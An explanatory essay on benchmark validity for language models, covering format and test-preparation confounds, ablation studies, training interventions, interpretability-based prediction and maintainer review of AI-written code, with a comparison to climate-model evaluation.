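Two models may differ on a benchmark because one knows more, or because one copes better with the way the questions are set. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, separated these for 56 open models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to report adding instructions and question-answering material to the main phase of training. To compare models with equal computation, they fitted

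$$\text{accuracy} = r + \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c) + \delta N.$$

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is training computation, and *c* is the point where scores start to rise above guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so δ is how much higher newer models score than older ones with the same training computation. δ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

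They then changed the format of MMLU. Normally the prompt lists four options and the model picks one. In the "cloze" format, the prompt contains only the question, and the option the model gives the highest probability as a continuation counts as its answer. In this format, the newer models' lead shrank to less than 1 point. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally use the cloze format, and the newer models had no significant lead on them. When the researchers rewrote these benchmarks as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points.

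The newer models' advantage on MMLU therefore came largely from being better at multiple-choice questions. Memorised MMLU answers could not explain it, because the same advantage appeared on other benchmarks when their format changed. Anyone using MMLU to predict how well a model answers questions in ordinary conversation would have overrated the newer models.

Test format can also affect comparisons between stages of a single model's training. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) tested saved copies of OLMo 7B, an open model, on analogies. It reports that the ability appeared earlier in training when the model only had to choose between given answers than when it had to produce one. An evaluator who used only the harder format would conclude that the ability appeared later than it did.

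### Equalise preparation

Changing the format works only when a question has two natural formats. Giving every model the same preparation works more generally. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing them on GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both benchmarks because the older models improved far more, some from chance accuracy to well above it.

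Fine-tuning also changed the comparisons between developers. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models seemed clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models, while the Pythia models did no better than chance at any size. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same curve. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, MMLU scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training instead of about 10²². The smaller models had already been able to learn the task, but their original scores did not show this.

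In the shared-cause equations, preparation for one type of test belongs to *u*, the part of X that does not come from the proposed cause. Fine-tuning all models equally should shrink *u* and make scores on different benchmarks agree better. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, looked for this effect by fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's own training questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Zhang (2026) gives an average τ of 0.52 across 61 models and 24 benchmarks without the fine-tuning. With it, τ rose to 0.76, according to Papernotes' summary of the study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. At these averages, two benchmarks would order 88% of model pairs the same way,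 up from 76%.

Some benchmarks have no training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a substitute that trains each model on a single example and then uses reinforcement learning to train it on the rest of the benchmark. This brought the rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark much closer together. However, it trains each model on the same questions that later determine its score.

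A lead that disappears after equal fine-tuning does not by itself prove that the newer models were no more capable. For MMLU, the cloze result shows that they didn't know much more than the older ones, but there is no such evidence for GSM8K. The newer models may have been better at mathematics because their developers had trained them on more of it, and fine-tuning on 600,000 problems may have taught the older models the same thing. Equal fine-tuning shows what each model can readily learn, which matters to someone who plans to adapt a model. Someone who will use the model as it is needs the original score, and Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing remains useful for this purpose.

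Better agreement between benchmarks doesn't establish a general ability either. After the fine-tuning, training computation accounted for 96% to 99% of the variation in the 56 models' scores, so the benchmarks may agree simply because some models had more training.

### Intervene inside the model

Neither step so far has identified anything inside a model. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried to do this through ablation, which means disabling parts of a network. They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of details from a passage, and used another language model to generate 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten experts reviewed a sample and matched the questions to the intended ability 92% of the time.

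To find the parameters behind an ability, they estimated how much the model's loss on those questions would change if each parameter w were set to zero:

$$\text{importance of } w \approx \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,w\right|.$$

The derivative is the change in the loss L for a small change in the parameter, so multiplying it by w gives the approximate effect of removing the parameter altogether. They zeroed the top 1.024% of parameters in the network's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. Then they ran ten benchmarks and calculated an impact score,

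$$\text{impact} = \frac{\text{original score} - \text{score after ablation}}{\text{original score} - \text{score from guessing}}.$$

An impact of 1 means the ablated model does no better than guessing, and an impact of 0 means the ablation made no difference.

By this measure, most benchmarks depended on several abilities, and it was hard to tell which ones from the benchmarks' names. LogiQA, a benchmark of logical reasoning, depended more on reasoning about time and everyday causes than on deduction. Some ablations even raised LogiQA scores by 1 or 2 points.

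Kim and colleagues give detailed scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on two of the abilities. Natural Questions, one of the two benchmarks, consists of factual questions with short answers. Guessing scores zero on both benchmarks.

| Ability whose parameters were zeroed | GSM8K score | Impact | Natural Questions score | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | | 17.9% | |
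| Recall from a passage | 73.5% | 0.05 | 12.0% | 0.33 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 74.2% | 0.04 | 13.6% | 0.24 |

Removing the parameters labelled "quantitative reasoning" lowered scores on factual questions proportionally six times as much as scores on mathematics. The factual test also lost more percentage points. Naming a river is unlikely to depend on arithmetic more than a mathematics problem does, so the parameters probably do other work as well, and the label describes the questions used to find them better than it describes what they do.

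Zeroing parameters throughout the network was even worse. The GSM8K score fell to about 10% for either ability, and the model began to produce repetitive, incoherent text. A drop that large would look like strong evidence for whichever ability an experimenter was testing.

Two controls would make ablation results easier to interpret. An experimenter can zero the same number of randomly chosen parameters, and can test tasks that should not need the ability. If zeroing the suspected parameters lowers performance on arithmetic but not on the other tasks, those parameters are a good candidate for the arithmetic mechanism.

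A mechanism found in one model may also be missing from another. Kim and colleagues compared the profiles of three models on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and considered an average of 0.64 broadly consistent. But two lists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, each rescaled to add up to 1, would typically score above 0.8 by the same formula. The three models may therefore rely on rather different mixtures of abilities.

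### Intervene in training

Ablation can show that a model needs a certain part, but not that a weaker model falls behind because it lacks that part. To test this, researchers have to add the missing part to the weaker model and see whether it catches up.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether test preparation explained why newer models outperformed older ones. They took models from before November 2023, kept one copy of each as a control and fine-tuned another for one pass through the task data. The fine-tuned copies beat the controls by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original leads of 7.3 and 19.1. Further fine-tuning of both groups reduced the difference to 0.6 points. The experiment reproduced the gap between older and newer models by changing one factor, then removed it, which is much stronger evidence than the original comparison.

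An ingredient can also enter during the main phase of training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to select web pages that resemble benchmark questions. The researchers scored 10 million pages by their similarity to the questions, then used those scores to train a classifier for the rest of the collection. Even the best matches were only moderately similar, scoring about 0.5 where 1 is a perfect match, so the method does not rely on copies of the questions. To test an account of one skill, a team could select pages that resemble questions on that skill alone and train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes those pages.

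Companies run less controlled experiments whenever they train an existing model further. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, built SWE-2 by applying more reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports gains of 4.5 to 5.8 points on four programming benchmarks, including a rise from 44.2% to 50.0% on Cognition's own FrontierCode 1.1.

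A month later, Cognition released a harder version of that benchmark. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores on both versions for SWE-2, Kimi K3 and six other models. The seven models other than SWE-2 all lie within 2 points of a straight line with a slope of 2.6. SWE-2 scored 50.0% on the old version, for which the line predicts about 34% on the new one, but it scored 23.9%.

The extra training helped on the new version, where Kimi K3 scored 17.7%, but the gain was 6 points, while the line implied 15. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of command-line tasks, SWE-2 scored 27.3%. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which had been less than a point ahead of SWE-2 on FrontierCode 1.1, scored 55.8%.

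Among the other models, a higher score on the old version probably came with many improvements. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks seems to have produced only some of them. The training may also have suited the old version in particular, since the same company designed both the benchmark and the training. The comparison can't separate these possibilities, because Cognition did not report results for a control copy of Kimi K3 given an equal amount of some other training. Still, the result clearly shows that a tight relation across models can fail when a developer changes one model in a particular way.

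### Predict beyond the test

Models G and R in the earlier example of addition had almost the same score on two-digit sums but used procedures that gave very different results on longer ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created a real situation of this kind. They trained 270 small networks to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules fitted every training example:

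- the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets;
- the brackets are also properly nested, so that no closing bracket comes before its partner.

The string "(())" passes both rules and "(()" fails both. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which pass the first rule and fail the second. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, so their scores could not be used to tell which rule they had learned. On the unfamiliar strings, most networks followed one rule or the other, while a few with a single layer classified strings by the first bracket alone.

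The team then looked for a sign of the rule in the networks' responses to familiar strings. In some networks, an attention head distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. Attention patterns also predicted the rule in networks that the team had held back from the analysis. A similar sign worked in 79 language models that had learned to turn English statements into questions.

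To test whether these heads carry out the nesting rule, the team forced every head to spread its attention evenly. In networks with one kind of head, accuracy on the unfamiliar strings fell, as expected if they do. In networks with another kind, accuracy rose, so those heads had been making the network worse at applying the rule, even though they predicted it about as well as the first kind.

Li and colleagues conclude that predicting behaviour is worthwhile even when the internal feature is not a cause. This is reasonable for forecasting networks from the same kind of training. The feature is then like an observable in an emergent relationship, where some unidentified process affects both it and the behaviour. But a developer who strengthened that second kind of head to reinforce the nesting rule would probably weaken the rule instead.

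The same experiment exposed a weakness in ablation studies. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. The networks may contain backup mechanisms that work on familiar input but fail on unfamiliar input. An ablation that leaves a benchmark score unchanged therefore doesn't show that the part is unimportant for an untested task, so researchers should measure the ablation's effect on both.

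Researchers can also use prediction to choose between explanations that have survived other tests. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a model might choose grammatical gender by responding to gender directly or by using a person's profession as a stand-in. Both explanations can hold up when researchers repeat the analysis. They differ only in their predictions for unfamiliar input, and the choice between them determines how a developer should correct the model.

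### Check in use

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and a solution counts as correct if the changed program passes a set of automated tests. Software maintainers also care whether a change is readable and follows the project's conventions.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark to review AI-written changes. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) covers 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They said whether they would accept it into the project and, if not, why.

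Maintainers can disagree about good work, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, approval was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests would not have been accepted.

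Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed real faults. Others worked but were badly written. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since they had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. In terms of the conditional sense of capability, the models may not have been aiming at what the maintainers wanted.

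METR also found that approval was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. When METR used only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap between approval and benchmark scores is well established for these models, but its growth is not, and newer models could behave differently.

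Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem.

FrontierCode is designed to reflect the judgement of project maintainers. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. A model must also write tests that fail on the original, faulty program, which shows that the tests detect the problem. Another language model grades qualities such as readability.

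In one task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning message through a new function. It used the function for the first line of a long message and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. The solution failed, although it would have passed ordinary tests of the program's behaviour.

Version 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the instructions don't mention. All eight models scored lower on this version than on the old one, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% to 45.5% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 43.9% to 19.3%, which widened the gap between them from about 11 points to 26.

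A high FrontierCode score should be a better sign of useful work than a high score on automatic tests alone, but it still depends on criteria written in advance and partly on grading by a language model. The obvious next test would be to give FrontierCode solutions, mixed with human work as in METR's study, to maintainers who had no part in writing the criteria, and compare their decisions with the scores.

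### One invented benchmark, step by step

The carrying example, with invented numbers, shows how the steps fit together. Suppose a benchmark has 100 bookkeeping problems, and half of them require five carries each. Model A solves all 50 problems that require no carrying and 40 of the 50 that do, for a score of 90. Model B solves 49 and 25, for a score of 74. An evaluator wants to predict how often each model will correctly total a real ledger that requires ten carries.

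The proposed account is that models differ in how reliably they carry a digit. If the probability of getting one carry right is *p*, and mistakes are independent, a sum with *n* carries comes out right with probability

$$p^n.$$

For A, *p*⁵ is 0.8, so *p*¹⁰ is 0.8², or 64%. For B, *p*¹⁰ is 0.5², or 25%. The evaluator writes down these predictions before testing either model on ledgers.

| Step | Result that fits the account | Result that counts against it |
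|---|---|---|
| Trace the spread | Problems with carrying supply 15 points of A's 16-point lead | Both kinds of problem contribute equally |
| Equalise preparation | After equal practice on bookkeeping questions without carries, A still solves 80% of the carrying problems and B about 50% | B also reaches 80%, so it had only been unused to the format |
| Intervene inside A | Disabling the suspected parts lowers carrying problems to 50% and ledgers to 25%, and other problems hardly change | Other problems suffer just as much |
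| Intervene in B's training | Practice at carrying raises carrying problems to 70% and ledgers to 49% | Carrying problems reach 70% but ledgers stay at 25% |
| Predict beyond the test | On ledgers with 20 carries, A gets 41% right and B 6% | A gets almost none right |
| Check in use | Bookkeepers accept nearly all of A's correct totals | They reject most of them because A overlooked missing invoices |

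Suppose the first three steps support the account but the training step does not. After practice, B solves 70% of the carrying problems but still totals only 25% of ledgers correctly. With 100 ledgers, chance would rarely move that figure by more than about 9 points, so the result is strong evidence against an account that predicted 49%.

The ablation result for A still holds because A cannot total ledgers without carrying. But something else must be limiting B. For instance, B may lose its place in long columns. Models that carry well may usually keep their place well too, because both skills improve with training. The benchmark would then predict how well ordinary models total ledgers, but fail for any model trained specifically on carrying. The evaluator should stop using the original account to explain why A and B differ on ledgers, and test the new one from the beginning.

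A failure at the last step caused by missing invoices would not refute the account of addition, but it would show that the account covers too little of the job.

Two models are also too few to explain a correlation across an ensemble. With a dozen, the evaluator could check whether each model's ledger score is close to the square of its score on the carrying problems. A model that scores far above that square on the ledger might be catching its own mistakes, which would mean the errors are not independent.

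### How the two fields compare

Language models are much easier to experiment on than the climate. Kim and colleagues needed about half an hour on eight graphics processors to find and disable the parameters for one ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 56 models the same training, and Li and colleagues created 270 networks for a single question. Webb and colleagues switched off the convection schemes in ten climate models, but nobody can do the equivalent experiment on the Earth itself.

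Predictions about model capabilities can also be tested sooner than predictions about climate. The line based on FrontierCode 1.1 scores proved wrong for SWE-2 within weeks of the model's release. Climate scientists waited six years for the flights near Barbados, which could measure only present-day clouds.

Climate scientists have physical equations that must balance, such as the energy budget that limits rainfall. The contributions to a correlation with climate sensitivity also add up to the whole correlation. A benchmark's ten impact scores have no similar constraint. They can overlap, leave out an important ability or add up to more than one, so researchers have no total to check them against.

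Capabilities are also hard to define. Two laboratories that measure "reasoning" may be testing different things, so their results may not be as directly comparable as two measurements of snow albedo. Ablation makes this worse, because one set of parameters can serve several abilities. Switching off a convection scheme in a climate model also has side effects, but modellers at least know which equations they have removed.

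Access to models is also uneven. Disabling parts of a network requires its parameters, which the developers of many leading models do not release. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could include only models whose developers had disclosed how much training text they used. Outsiders can still test a closed model on new questions and ask users to judge its work, but they depend on the developer for most experiments on its internals or training.

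Finally, developers can respond to the measurement. Once a benchmark becomes popular, they have a reason to train for it, which can change how its scores relate to everything else. Lu and colleagues keep FrontierCode's tasks private to keep them out of training data. This protects the scores, but it also prevents other researchers from tracing a model's failures to particular tasks.
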